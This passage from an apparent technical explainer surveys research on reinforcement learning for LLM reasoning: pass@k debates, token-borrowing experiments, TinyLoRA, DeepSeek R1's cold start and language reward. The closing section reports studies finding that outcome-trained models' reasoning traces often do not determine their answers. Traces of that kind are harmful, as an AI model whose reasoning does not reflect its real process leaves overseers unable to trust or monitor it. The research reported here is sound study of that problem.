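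These gains can't all be credited to reinforcement. Each of the three rounds began with fine-tuning on 20 to 43 worked solutions from a stronger model, and the comparison with ordinary GRPO doesn't separate the effect of those solutions from that of the better-chosen questions. Some starting scores are also suspiciously low. A model distilled from a later version of R1 solved no AIME 2024 problems on the first try and 16.7% of them within 256 tries, which suggests that responses were cut off at the length limit or that the grader missed correct answers. Training that fixed only these faults would raise the scores without giving the model new ability.

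### Small gains that multiply

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, propose how reinforcement could produce new abilities from old ones. Suppose a problem takes five steps and the model gets each right 30% of the time, independently of the others. Its chance of solving the whole problem is $0.3^5$, about 0.24%. If reinforcement raises the success rate on each step to 70%, that chance rises to $0.7^5$, about 17%. The model can then sometimes solve a problem that had seemed beyond it, although it has learned no new steps.

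They tested this with four invented systems of calculation, so the problems could not have appeared in pretraining. In one, modelled loosely on the Enigma cipher machine, a state is three letters, and combining two states adds the letters' positions in the alphabet, counting A as 0 and wrapping around after Z. Combining A, C, Z with B, B, C gives B, D, B. They trained the models with GRPO on 12,800 single-step problems only, then tested them on 800 problems of two to five steps. Of the problems that a model had failed in all 128 attempts before training, 22.6% rose to a success rate of at least 12.5%, and these averaged about 60%. A model's success rate on a whole problem correlated well with the product of its success rates on the separate steps (0.69 to 0.96). Some single-step skills got worse during training, especially in the Llama and Gemma models, which can shrink coverage even as the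 average rises.

Wang and colleagues call this a new ability because they define an ability by what a model can solve in a realistic number of attempts. But 128 failures are weak evidence that the base model can't solve a problem. A model with a 0.24% chance of success per attempt has about a 73% chance of failing 128 times in a row, and a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,024 attempts. By the standard of Yue and colleagues, such a base model could already solve the problem.

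The disagreement is partly about words for five-step problems, but less so as problems get longer. With 20 steps, the same per-step improvement raises the success rate from about one in 29 billion to one in 1,250. The base model still "contains" the solution in the sense that its probability isn't zero, but the same is true of a model that picks tokens at random. Large-$k$ tests on short competition problems can't reveal this kind of gain, because the base model has a realistic chance of solving those problems.

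### Borrowing single tokens

Pass@k compares the outputs of two finished models. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, altered the base model's text as it was being generated to find out which changes account for the gain from reinforcement. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO on mathematics questions, without fine-tuning it first, and tested it on the 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025, sampling 16 responses to each. Reinforcement raised pass@1 from 10.0% to 19.3% and changed the model's style. The trained model nearly always opened with "Alright, I have this problem", used "Wait" 5.7 times per response compared with 0.3 for the base model, and wrote twice as much.

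Their main procedure runs both models side by side on the same growing text. Call the base model's most likely next token $b_t$ and the trained model's $r_t$:

- If $b_t$ and $r_t$ differ, the procedure writes $r_t$.
- If they agree, it samples the next token from the base model as usual.

The two models disagreed at about 4% of positions. Using the trained model's token at those positions raised the base model's pass@1 to 18.4%, recovering 90.5% of the gain (95% interval from 77% to 109%). On MATH-500, an easier set of competition problems, the same procedure recovered between 86.5% and 106.6% of the gain for three pairs of models, including a Llama pair.

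| What writes the response | Pass@1 on AIME | Share of the gain |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.0% | 0% |
| Base model, power sampling at selected positions | 9.8% | none |
| Base model, forced to open with "Alright" | 13.2% | 35% |
| The same, plus the base model's own top token wherever the models disagree | 14.7% | 51% |
| Base model with the trained model's token wherever they disagree | 18.4% | 90.5% |
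| Trained model | 19.3% | 100% |

The oddest result is in the third row, where starting the answer with "Alright" recovers a third of the gain from reinforcement. The base model otherwise opens in many ways, often by calculating at once. A plausible explanation is that "Alright" may have tended to introduce long, careful working in the pretraining text. If so, part of the gain comes from choosing which text to imitate. The exact share is uncertain because forcing "Alright, I" gave only 11.6%, and the base model's score varied between about 8.2% and 10.3% from run to run.

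The later tokens contributed more, adding 5.2 points after the same opening, or 56% of the whole gain. Zhang and colleagues looked at 38 correct responses to problems that the base model had failed 16 times out of 16. Three-quarters of the replacements were ordinary changes of wording, and words like "Alright" and "Wait" made up about 2%. One of the other replacements came after the response had reached a total of 809, where the trained model's token started a check for double counting.

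Simple rules for inserting "Wait" did not have the same effect. Forcing the word whenever the base model started a new heading after a formula reduced accuracy to 4.5%. Forcing it whenever it was among the five most likely tokens gave 6.3%, and all 282 responses with six or more forced insertions were wrong. The trained model uses "Wait" almost as often without harm. It has learned when to stop and check, and inserting the word alone does not give the base model that ability.

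Power sampling tests another simple explanation, that reinforcement only exaggerates the base model's existing preferences. It raises the probability of each whole response to a power, here the fourth, and rescales. If one response is twice as likely as another, it becomes 16 times as likely. There are too many possible responses to compute this directly, so the method generates a response in blocks, repeatedly proposes a rewrite of part of it, and accepts or rejects each rewrite according to the probabilities. It needs no training or verifier. Aayush Karan and Yilun Du, who proposed it, reported results close to GRPO's on MATH-500.

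In Zhang and colleagues' tests, power sampling recovered 18% to 27% of the gain from reinforcement on MATH-500. On AIME, it did no better overall than always choosing the base model's most likely token. This was partly because the share of AIME responses that never reached an answer rose from 12.2% to 22.4% with power sampling, and more responses got stuck in repetition. Power sampling can also be expected to fail on hard problems because it favours whatever the base model finds likely, right or wrong, and the base model is wrong on AIME 90% of the time. Reinforcement instead favours responses that the verifier accepts. The result is therefore evidence against the idea that reinforcement merely makes the base model more confident, but it is consistent with the idea that reinforcement picks out correct responses the base model could already write.

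At 256 attempts, the trained model had lost its lead. It solved 61.4% of the problems and the base model 61.6%, as Yue and colleagues would predict. But the base model with borrowed tokens solved 67.5%, significantly more than the trained model, though its lead over the base model alone could still be chance. To check whether the gain came merely from having two models, the researchers drew whole responses from one or the other at random, in proportions that matched pass@1. This mixture solved only 61.5%. So reinforcement had taught the trained model choices that were more useful than its own pass@256 suggests, because the narrowing of its output had hidden part of their benefit.

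### An update of 26 bytes

Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, measured the change in the model's parameters instead of its text. Ordinary training adjusts billions of numbers. Their method, TinyLoRA, freezes them all and adds a correction $\Delta W$ to each weight matrix $W$:

$$\Delta W=U\Sigma\,(v_1P_1+v_2P_2+\dots+v_uP_u)\,V^{\top}$$

The matrices $U$, $\Sigma$ and $V$ come from factoring $W$ and keep only its strongest directions. The $P_i$ are small, fixed random matrices. Training adjusts only the numbers $v_1,\dots,v_u$, and every layer of the model can share them. With 13 of these numbers at two bytes each, the whole update takes 26 bytes.

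Trained by GRPO with only 13 parameters, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 91% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate worked solutions, reached 83% with the same number of parameters. Morris and colleagues attribute the difference to what the model must store under each method. A worked solution contains many details that don't affect the answer, and fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce these along with the details that do. A correctness reward carries at most one bit per response, but that bit indicates whether the answer is right. They suggest that the model already had the knowledge needed for GSM8K and that training changed its style, perhaps by making it write longer responses.

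The gain from training 13 parameters could be 15 points or about three, because the paper is inconsistent about the model's score before training. The text gives 76%, but the table of results gives 88.2% and lists 76.0% for a smaller model. On harder tests, the small update fell further short of full training. Averaged over six benchmarks, 13 parameters recovered about two-thirds of the gain from full training for this model, and 196 parameters recovered 87%. For Qwen2.5-7B-Math, which had more to gain, 196 parameters recovered only 29%. On AIME 2024, they raised that model's score from 13.3% to 20.0%, while full training raised it to 40.0%.

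### Whether few changes mean nothing new

The size of an update is a poor guide to the size of its effect, so neither the 26-byte update nor the 4% of tokens shows that reinforcement teaches a model next to nothing. The 26 bytes work only together with about 15 gigabytes of existing parameters, and they measure how briefly one can describe the change to someone who already has those parameters. The starting model was also unusually favourable, because Alibaba had already tuned it to follow instructions and most of the test was within its ability before training began. Since the model started near the top of an easy benchmark, the experiment can't show how much training a hard skill needs.

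The 4% figure is misleading for a different reason. Each borrowed token becomes part of the text that the model continues, so it can also change the tokens after it. With borrowed tokens, the average response grew from 3,248 to 6,217 tokens, almost the trained model's length, although the base model still wrote 96% of the tokens. The other 4% is about 250 tokens per response. By definition, none of these was the base model's first choice, so the base model gave each a probability of at most one half. If all 250 mattered, the base model would make the same choices less than once in $10^{75}$ attempts. Since most were changes of wording, far fewer can have mattered. If only ten did, the chance of the base model making all ten choices is at most one in 1,024.

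A chess comparison shows the flaw in this inference. If a grandmaster watches a club player's games and overrules one or two moves out of 40 in each, the club player will win many more games while still choosing at least 95% of the moves. The grandmaster nevertheless knows things the club player doesn't. Agreement on routine moves is weak evidence about the difference between two players, and most tokens in a mathematical solution are routine. A useful control would be to substitute tokens from a much stronger model that had learned from other sources. If a small share of tokens again produced most of the gain, that sparsity would clearly not be evidence about whether reinforcement had taught the model anything new.

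The base model's results with many attempts support the sceptics. Qwen3-4B-Base solved as many AIME problems in 256 tries as its trained version did, so for most of this gain, the base model could already produce the solutions. Zhang and colleagues don't claim that reinforcement created reasoning paths unavailable to the base model. For models of this size, trained for hundreds of steps on competition problems, greater reliability explains most of the improvement researchers have measured. The main reason not to extend this conclusion to long problems is that the probabilities of getting each step right multiply.

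### Proofs that nobody had written

In 2026, AI systems solved open problems in mathematics, so a model that starts by imitating human text isn't limited to what people have written. The proofs don't show whether imitation or reinforcement supplied this ability, because models trained only by imitation also write sentences and solutions found nowhere in their training text.

It would help to repeat Yue and colleagues' original comparison on open problems, testing the same model before and after reinforcement on the same problems with the same number of attempts. A proof checker such as Lean, which examines every step of a formal proof, would make the comparison cleaner than any AIME test because a lucky guess can't pass. If each step's reliability matters as much as Wang and colleagues' arithmetic implies, the base model should fall furthest behind on the longest proofs. If it kept up on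 those proofs, given enough attempts, that would be strong evidence that even these discoveries were within reach of what the model had learned by imitation.

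## Cold-start fine-tuning on example reasoning

R1-Zero learned to reason without imitating example traces chosen to teach reasoning, but its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between languages. For R1, DeepSeek began with a cold start, fine-tuning the model on example traces before reinforcement learning. Most of these traces began as R1-Zero outputs.

### How DeepSeek made the examples

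The supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* describes the procedure, which went roughly like this:

1. DeepSeek gathered thousands of varied reasoning questions.
2. R1-Zero wrote several traces for each question at a temperature of 1.0. Temperature is a setting that divides the model's logits before sampling. At 1.0 the model's own probabilities apply, and lower values favour the likeliest tokens. DeepSeek tests its models at 0.6, so these samples were more varied than usual.
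3. Software threw out traces with wrong answers, along with those that repeated themselves or mixed languages.
4. Human annotators rewrote some of the traces in a natural, conversational style.
5. A language model took these rewrites as examples and rewrote more traces in the same style. DeepSeek used its chat model, DeepSeek-V3, to tidy the reasoning and translate it into the language of the question. V3 also wrote a short solution to follow each trace, because R1-Zero had given only the final answer there.
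6. People checked the model's rewrites.
7. DeepSeek fine-tuned V3-Base on the result, which produced Dev1.

Programming questions needed more preparation. DeepSeek collected 5,151 problems from the contest site Codeforces and 2,504 from AtCoder, but neither site publishes its test cases. DeepSeek therefore had an older model, DeepSeek-V2.5, write programs to generate them. It dropped any test that known correct solutions failed, then chose tests that known incorrect solutions failed. For simple questions like "1 + 1 = ?", DeepSeek had V3 write brief traces to keep the responses short.

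In an invented example based on the earlier question about multiples of 6 and 8, the raw trace might read "16 + 12 = 28, common multiples 4, so 24", and the rewritten version might read "I have 16 multiples of 6 and 12 of 8, but I've counted some numbers twice, so I need to take those off". Both use the same solution, which R1-Zero found through outcome training. The style of the rewritten version came from people, either directly or through a model that copied them. When DeepSeek had V3 write the short solution, it told V3 not to add reasoning steps that weren't in the trace.

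People influenced the structure of the reasoning as well as its wording. DeepSeek preferred traces in which the model first works to understand the problem, then reasons in detail, reflecting and checking its work. R1-Zero could produce such traces, so DeepSeek's complaint that human solutions leave out reflection is a weak objection to this kind of imitation.

### Why R1 writes "I"

DeepSeek says it used cold-start examples mainly for product reasons, because users find reasoning more intuitive and engaging when it reads like a person's train of thought. R1-Zero tended to write "we" or avoid the first person, whereas R1 writes "I" more often. DeepSeek warns that this vivid style may lead users to trust the model more than they should, and that it mostly reflects DeepSeek's own engineering and doesn't indicate human-like intelligence.

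When R1 writes that it is confused or wants to double-check, the phrasing is poor evidence of what reinforcement learning does to a model, because the cold start made that style standard. Similar phrasing did occasionally appear without a cold start. *DeepSeek-R1* quotes an intermediate version of R1-Zero, which had none, interrupting its algebra with "Wait, wait. Wait." and an "aha moment". But R1-Zero's base model, V3-Base, had already been trained on a great deal of text in which people talk like this.

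DeepSeek also admits that the rewriting may have a drawback, since R1-Zero's raw reasoning may have potential beyond what people can currently demonstrate.

### What happened to the scores

Dev1 scored 59.0% on AIME 2024, down from 77.9% for R1-Zero. The score on IF-Eval, which tests whether a model follows explicit instructions about the form of its answer, rose from 46.6 to 71.7. Reinforcement learning then raised the AIME score to 74.0% in Dev2.

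Dev1 is V3-Base fine-tuned on the cold-start examples, not a fine-tuned R1-Zero, so its lower score does not show that fine-tuning damaged R1-Zero. V3-Base had scored 15.6%, and a few thousand examples closed about 70% of the gap between that and R1-Zero's score, which had taken 10,400 steps of reinforcement learning to reach. This is a striking result for imitation, although the examples were themselves a product of those 10,400 steps. DeepSeek attributes the remaining gap to the small size of the cold-start set.

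Dev2 still scored 3.9 points lower than R1-Zero. DeepSeek hypothesizes that human patterns of reasoning limit what a model explores, but the gap is only weak evidence for this. All of R1's training took less than half as many GPU hours as R1-Zero's, so Dev2 had less than half as much reinforcement learning. Its reward also included a bonus for keeping to one language, which DeepSeek found slightly reduced performance. The gap is also small, at a little over one question on a 30-question contest.

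The first version of *DeepSeek-R1*, from January 2025, was more positive about human influence. It reported that a cold start designed with human priors performed better than R1-Zero, which it then listed at 71.0% on AIME. The final R1 scored higher, at 79.8%, but stage-by-stage scores published later show that the cold start and the first round of reinforcement learning did not produce that lead by themselves.

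### Format, stability and the first success

That first version also gave a technical reason for the cold start: it avoids an unstable early period when reinforcement begins from a base model. The case for a cold start is strongest when a task requires a format that the model hardly ever produces. In *Glance, Scrutinize, and Think* (2026), the model has to spot unusual events in video by calling a tool that returns closely spaced frames from a chosen stretch. Training collapsed when reinforcement was applied directly to the base model. The model rarely called the tool, and when it did, it often made no use of the new frames and went back to describing the video in general terms, so there was almost no good tool use to reward.

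*InftyThink+* (2026) reports a similar collapse for a model that must reason over several rounds with a fixed structure. *Think, Look, and Revise* (2026) compares training methods for a 3-billion-parameter model that uses tools to inspect images and correct itself. On CVBench, a test of visual understanding, the model scored 75.3% with reinforcement learning alone, 77.9% with fine-tuning alone, and 83.8% with fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning.

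A cold start can also reduce the number of groups in which every response fails. *When Every Rollout Fails* (2026) had a larger Qwen model attempt 500 software tasks and 500 web research tasks, then fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on the attempts that passed a verifier. Qwen3-8B's success rate rose from 8.6% to 11.2% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, and from 12.7% to 16.4% on BrowseComp-Plus, a research test. If every software task had the average success rate, the share of 16-response groups with at least one success would rise from 76% to 85%, a useful but modest gain. The newer Qwen3.5-9B went into reinforcement learning without a cold start, so the need for one may shrink as starting models improve.

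A cold start sometimes mainly improves how a model reasons, with little effect on its scores. *MM-ReCoder* (2026) trains a model to write code that reproduces a chart, look at the result and correct the code. With reinforcement learning alone, the model learned to do this and performed only about 1% worse than with a cold start, but its reasoning was very short and abstract. After a cold start, it described the differences between the two images and listed its changes before coding. In the same experiments, a cold start on examples with only a single attempt at each chart left the model too weak at multi-turn conversations for reinforcement learning to produce self-correction.

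### When imitation gets in the way

Poor examples can leave a model worse off than none. The developers of *VideoAuto-R1* (2026) fine-tuned a video model on existing reasoning traces and compared it with the untouched model, before and after reinforcement, on three benchmarks:

| Training | First benchmark | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.0 | 67.1 | 54.7 |
| Fine-tuning on traces | 60.1 | 64.0 | 53.8 |
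| Reinforcement | 66.1 | 71.2 | 56.4 |
| Fine-tuning, then reinforcement | 61.7 | 64.3 | 53.5 |

Reinforcement hardly repaired the damage. The developers blame the low quality of the traces and dropped the cold start.

Bad habits in the examples can be hard to notice during fine-tuning. *HaPRL* (2026) studied a model that searches images for details and found that checkpoints with a lower fine-tuning loss often behaved worse when they had to act, cropping the same part of an image repeatedly. The loss measures only how well the model predicts someone else's text, but during reinforcement learning the model continues its own text, including its mistakes. The researchers removed examples dominated by phrases about recovering from errors, because the model reproduced these phrases in endless loops. They chose the checkpoint for starting reinforcement learning by observing how candidates handled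 20 new questions.

Good examples may still narrow what the policy tries. Entropy measures how widely a model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens $v$:

$$H_t=-\sum_v \pi_\theta(v\mid x,y_{<t})\,\log \pi_\theta(v\mid x,y_{<t})$$

Entropy is low when a model puts most of its probability on one token. Two equally likely tokens give an entropy of 0.69, and a 99-to-1 split gives 0.06. When entropy is low, the 16 responses in a group resemble each other, so reinforcement learning has less variety to select from. *Magistral* (2025), a paper from the French company Mistral, reports that a cold start left the company's smaller reasoning model with far lower entropy. Mistral compensated by raising the upper clipping limit in GRPO to 0.3. Even with that limit, a token at 1% is rewarded for rising only as far as 1.3% in one update.

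The cold start was nevertheless worth having. Mistral trained the same 24-billion-parameter model in three ways, using traces from its larger reasoning model for the fine-tuning:

| Test | Fine-tuning only | Reinforcement only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 65.4 | 65.8 | 70.7 |
| AIME 2025 | 55.6 | 51.9 | 62.8 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 63.4 | 68.8 | 68.2 |
| LiveCodeBench v5 (programming) | 52.2 | 46.4 | 55.8 |

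The model with both kinds of training did best on three of these four tests. The only hint of narrowing is that it scored 83.3% on AIME 2024, against 90.0% for the model that was only fine-tuned, when Mistral took the most common answer from 64 responses to each question. That gap is two questions, and the two models tied on AIME 2025.

### Teaching a pattern without human rationales

DeepSeek's annotators supplied a way of reasoning, but the solutions came from elsewhere. In *Reasoning Pattern Matters*, Pang, Cao and Luo (2025) tested how much human-written reasoning a cold start needs. They chose tasks in which one procedure solves every case. In their main task, the model decides whether two numbers in a financial document state the same fact. For example, a table in the mining company BHP's annual report gives 1,257,674 treasury shares for 2024, and a paragraph elsewhere gives the same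 number as at 30 June 2024. The procedure is to find each number, work out what it refers to, match up the names and dates, and decide.

Eight annotators wrote explanations, called rationales, for 10,000 such pairs, and two financial experts checked them. Pang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on these or on various substitutes, then applied reinforcement on 100,000 pairs with answers but no rationales. The scores below are F1, which penalises both missed matches and false ones, on annual reports:

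| What the model imitated first | F1 after reinforcement |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 77.1 |
| 10,000 human rationales | 83.2 |
| 1,000 human rationales | 82.3 |
| 1,000 human rationales, a quarter made wrong on purpose | 82.6 |
| 1,000 raw traces from a large reasoning model | 79.4 |
| 1,000 rationales the same large model wrote to a set pattern | 83.6 |

Fine-tuning on human rationales clearly helped. Before reinforcement learning, the model scored 59.4 with 10,000 rationales and 49.1 with 1,000. Reinforcement learning almost closed this gap, even when a quarter of the 1,000 rationales contained deliberate errors. Presumably it could correct the details once the model followed roughly the right procedure.

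For the last row, Pang and colleagues gave the large model the four steps and two human-written examples, but withheld the answer so it couldn't reason backwards from it. The resulting rationales matched ten times as many human ones. They also beat the same model's unguided traces by four points, so the pattern itself helped, beyond any benefit from copying a stronger model. A second task, sorting bank transactions into 62 categories, gave the same ranking.

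People still wrote the steps and the two examples, so the model indirectly imitates a human procedure. Pang and colleagues limit their claim to tasks with a fixed procedure. Contest mathematics isn't such a task, because each problem may need a different approach, but models may still learn general habits of work for it in a similar way. In the Countdown experiments by Gandhi and colleagues, traces that checked and backtracked but reached wrong answers prepared Llama for reinforcement learning as well as correct traces did.

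Pang and colleagues also looked for the words that most affected the model's final answer. They replaced a token with an alternative, let the model continue, and counted how often the answer changed. After a cold start on human rationales, the most influential words were specific to the task, such as "different" and "annual". With reinforcement learning alone, they were more often general connectives like "but", "because" and "if". The model without a cold start had learned to reason in a generic way and had learned the task's procedure less well.

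### Developers who keep the cold start

Alibaba's Qwen team deliberately kept its cold start small. According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), the team took questions that an ordinary chat model couldn't answer without reasoning and had QwQ-32B, Alibaba's earlier reasoning model, write several responses to each. Human annotators assessed the responses to questions that QwQ consistently got wrong. The team then removed responses with wrong answers, repetition, apparent guesswork or unsuitable mixing of languages, and trained on a selection of the rest. It advises using as few examples and training steps as possible, to teach basic patterns of reasoning without limiting what reinforcement learning can add.

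Reinforcement learning then raised the largest Qwen3 model's score on AIME 2024 from 70.1% to 85.1%, in 170 steps on 3,995 questions. Even with a deliberately light cold start, the model could already solve most of the AIME problems before reinforcement learning began, and it had learned much of its way of working by imitating an older model.

The *Nanbeige4-3B Technical Report* (2025) takes the opposite view. Its developers tested cold starts of 0.5 million to 35 million examples on a 3-billion-parameter model and settled on tens of millions, although the common advice is that tens or hundreds of thousands are enough. R1's second round of fine-tuning used only 800,000. Model size may explain the disagreement with Qwen. A small model discovers less through reinforcement, so settling its behaviour in advance does less harm and copying a stronger model helps it more.

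The boundary between cold-start fine-tuning and earlier training has also become vague. *Introducing LongCat-Flash-Thinking* (2025), which describes a reasoning model from the Chinese company Meituan, counts mid-training on reasoning data as part of the cold start, along with a compact round of fine-tuning that comes after it. A developer could skip the fine-tuning, say that reinforcement learning began from a base model, and still have trained that model on a large amount of example reasoning.

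Choosing the questions well can have some of the same effect as a cold start. RLHF Book's *Lecture 5* describes the training of Kimi 1.5, a Chinese model released on the same day as R1, as emphasizing scale and curriculum. Kimi's developers scheduled questions by difficulty, filtered them during training to keep the signal useful, and gradually lengthened the responses. Like a cold start, this reduces the number of groups in which every response fails, but it changes the questions rather than the policy's habits.

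### Developers who skip it

Mistral trained its larger model, Magistral Medium, by reinforcement learning without any example reasoning traces. Its AIME 2024 score rose from 26.8% to 73.6%, close to Dev2's. But Mistral started from an instruct model, which had already been fine-tuned to follow instructions, whereas DeepSeek started R1-Zero from a base model. Mistral could therefore state the required format in the prompt and give no reward to responses that ignored it. The prompt also told the model to be "as casual and as long as you want" in its thinking, and Mistral found that this phrase increased entropy and improved exploration. Prompting gave Mistral part of what DeepSeek got by fine-tuning on rewritten traces, but it worked only because the model had already learned to follow requests by imitation.

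Two reports from 2026 describe models of about a trillion parameters that began reinforcement learning without a cold start. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) holds that "capabilities should be learned, not inherited". Its developers argue that intelligence copied from another model is quicker to acquire but less steerable and less robust over a long course of reinforcement learning. They avoided text written by language models in pretraining and tried to remove it from their sources, and they say the model saw no reasoning traces before reinforcement learning. After that training, it scored 97.0% on AIME 2025.

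This shows that a strong reasoning model doesn't need a cold start. Finding out whether skipping one is better would require training the same base model both ways. Microsoft AI also relied heavily on the older kind of imitation, with 30 trillion tokens of pretraining and 3.55 trillion of mid-training that emphasised science, mathematics and code. Compared with R1, it removed the imitation of other models and of selected traces but kept the imitation of people.

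Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Ring-Zero*, found that their base model rarely wrote step-by-step derivations because it assigned very low probabilities to the tokens that begin them. They replaced ordinary clipping with a cap on each token's weight, so that every token still contributed, and gave longer responses more weight. This produced reasoning without examples. A trillion-parameter model learned from fewer samples and scored higher than one with 104 billion parameters, but the traces grew so long and repetitive that they threatened to destabilize training.

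To fix this, Tang and colleagues fine-tuned the original base model on the reinforced model's shortest correct traces, after the model had cut whatever it identified as redundant, and then resumed reinforcement. DeepSeek did something similar when it turned R1-Zero's traces into a cold start for R1. In both cases, a base model imitates the filtered work of its own reinforced version. But DeepSeek used human annotators and a model that copied their style to edit the traces, while Tang and colleagues left the editing to the reinforced model.

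Tang and colleagues list human-sounding writing among the behaviours that emerged spontaneously in the model, without human editors. Reinforcement may have favoured this style because it helps, but the base model had to be able to produce it first. By 2026, a base model could have learned it from human conversation and also from published traces of models like R1, where DeepSeek's annotators had added the "I".

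## Readability fixes after R1-Zero

DeepSeek's cold start taught R1 to write readable traces before reinforcement learning began, but a reward for correct answers does not keep them readable. R1-Zero had already mixed English and Chinese in a single response. For R1, DeepSeek added a reward for staying in one language.

### Why R1-Zero mixed languages

R1-Zero's reward did not depend on what the model wrote in its trace. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek left the trace unconstrained to see how the model would develop by itself. V3-Base was trained mostly on Chinese and English text, and the supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* gives this as a possible cause of the language mixing.

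Partway through an English trace, V3-Base assigns a small probability to continuing in Chinese. If the policy samples such a continuation, GRPO tends to reinforce the Chinese tokens when the answer is right and discourage them when it is wrong. If switching languages has no effect on accuracy, these updates roughly cancel out, and switching can become more or less frequent without any correction. If switching helps, training makes it more frequent. A human reader might object in both cases, but R1-Zero's reward did not measure readability.

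### A reward for keeping to one language

The language-consistency reward is the share of words in the trace that belong to the target language:

$$R_{\text{language}}=\frac{\text{number of words in the target language}}{\text{number of words}}$$

DeepSeek added this share directly to the rest of the reward, on reasoning questions and other prompts alike. A correct answer earns 1, so the two terms have the same maximum. The table shows two groups of four responses, leaving out the format reward, which is the same for all of them:

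| Group | Answer | Words in target language | Reward | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed | Right | 100% | 2.0 | +1.08 |
| Mixed | Right | 90% | 1.9 | +0.89 |
| Mixed | Wrong | 100% | 1.0 | −0.80 |
| Mixed | Wrong | 80% | 0.8 | −1.18 |
| All right | Right | 100% | 2.0 | +1.00 |
| All right | Right | 100% | 2.0 | +1.00 |
| All right | Right | 90% | 1.9 | −1.00 |
| All right | Right | 90% | 1.9 | −1.00 |

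In the mixed group, correctness matters most. The right answer, with 90% of its words in the target language, easily outscores the wrong answer with 100%. A wrong answer can never outscore a right one on these two terms, and it can tie only if the right one has no words in the target language.

In the group where every answer is right, language alone decides which responses training reinforces. Without the language reward, the policy would have learned nothing from this group. Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the language reward produces scores as large as those in a group where half the answers are wrong. The scores would be just as large if the two lower-scoring responses had 99% of their words in the target language instead of 90%. As a model improves and more of its groups are entirely correct, more of its training is about language. Language also decides the scores when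 every answer is wrong, so GRPO reinforces wrong responses for keeping to the target language.

DeepSeek kept the language reward in R1's second round of reinforcement learning, but the model still often mixed languages, particularly when the training prompts were in several languages. DeepSeek also filtered mixed-language traces out of the data for later fine-tuning.

The language reward fits neither outcome training nor imitation training, because it scores only the reasoning trace and gives the model no text to copy. DeepSeek used reinforcement here to keep the model's writing like a person's, which is usually done through imitation.

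The language-consistency reward makes traces resemble human writing only superficially, since a trace of English words in random order would earn the full reward. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (Sullivan and Koller, 2026) points out that bilingual people often mix languages too, which linguists call code-switching. DeepSeek justifies the reward on the grounds that readers prefer traces in one language.

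### The cost of the language reward

To measure the effect of the language consistency reward, DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B with and without it for about 5,000 steps. Language consistency held steady with the reward and gradually declined without it. The decline seems to have been modest, because DeepSeek plots it on a scale that starts at about 86%. With the reward, scores were comparable on AIME and slightly lower on LiveCodeBench, a programming test.

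This model had already learned from R1's cold-start data, which DeepSeek had cleaned of mixed language. Outcome training still made it less consistent in keeping to one language, so clean starting data isn't enough to prevent mixed-language traces. The small loss in programming is weaker evidence, because it comes from a single 7-billion-parameter model and may not hold for R1.

Restricting a model to one language could plausibly hurt its reasoning, because mixing languages can help. *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning* (2025) reports that a model did significantly better on Chinese prompts when it was free to mix languages than when it had to use only one. A switch can supply a term that the first language lacks, or give the model a fresh start after a bad line of reasoning. Other switches break up a coherent argument or make no difference. The researchers trained a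 small classifier to steer the model towards useful switches as it writes, which is more selective than DeepSeek's remedy.

*Think Multilingual, Not Harder* (2026) finds a similar split in more than 80,000 traces. Correct answers were more common when the model switched languages without changing the meaning, and less common when it switched often. But frequent switching may be a symptom of struggling with a question rather than a cause of wrong answers. DeepSeek's reward only counts words, so it doesn't distinguish helpful switches from harmful ones.

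### Whether a readable trace is informative

People who read a trace usually want to know how the model reached its answer. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist who reviewed DeepSeek's paper for *Nature*, doubts that traces show this. In Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models*, he notes that outcome training also rewards the detours and dead ends in a successful response. He thinks it strange to conclude that a model trained this way has learned something about the process.

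Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, tested this with two measures. The first, Causal Importance of Reasoning (CIR), measures how much the model's answer depends on its trace. The researchers cut the trace off after $k$ tokens, make the model answer at once, and record the probability $p_k$ of the answer it gave after the full trace of $T$ tokens:

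$$\text{CIR}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T}\text{JS}(p_k,\,p_T)$$

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric variant of KL divergence that compares each of two distributions with their average. Here each distribution has only two outcomes, the model's answer and anything else. If the answer's probability is 0.9 before the trace begins and stays there, CIR is zero. If the probability is 0.1 for the first half of the trace and 0.9 for the second, CIR is about 0.18 with natural logarithms.

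The second measure, Sufficiency of Reasoning (SR), tests whether someone else could get the answer from the trace. The researchers delete the answer from the trace and ask another model, GPT-4o-mini, to work it out twice, once with the original question and once without. SR is 1 if the two answers agree and 0 otherwise. A trace can therefore pass with steps missing, and it may fail even if it is clear to a reader who has the question.

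Yu and colleagues trained instruction-tuned models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters on 40 tasks from ReasoningGym, a collection of puzzles with automatic checkers. For Qwen2.5-3B, their main example, training improved accuracy, but CIR fell on 19 tasks and SR on 17. On 18 tasks CIR ended below 0.1, so the model's answer was largely fixed before it wrote any reasoning. Both measures rose reliably only where accuracy had risen by more than 50 percentage points.

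In many of these cases, the model may not have needed a trace. To check, the researchers trained the same model to answer directly. On tasks where both measures had ended below 0.15, direct answering did about as well as reasoning, and on average five points better. On tasks where either measure was high, training with reasoning scored 18 points higher. In a geometry task, for example, the model worked out the equations of lines in its traces and used the results. In a task about rotating and cropping grids of numbers, the traces shrank to vague plans while accuracy improved. Contest mathematics is probably more like the geometry task, since a model can rarely guess the answer to an AIME problem without working it out.

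A little imitation largely fixed the uninformative traces. Yu and colleagues took eight tasks where both measures were near zero and fine-tuned the model on traces from OpenAI's o3-mini, leaving out the final answers. They then applied reinforcement as before:

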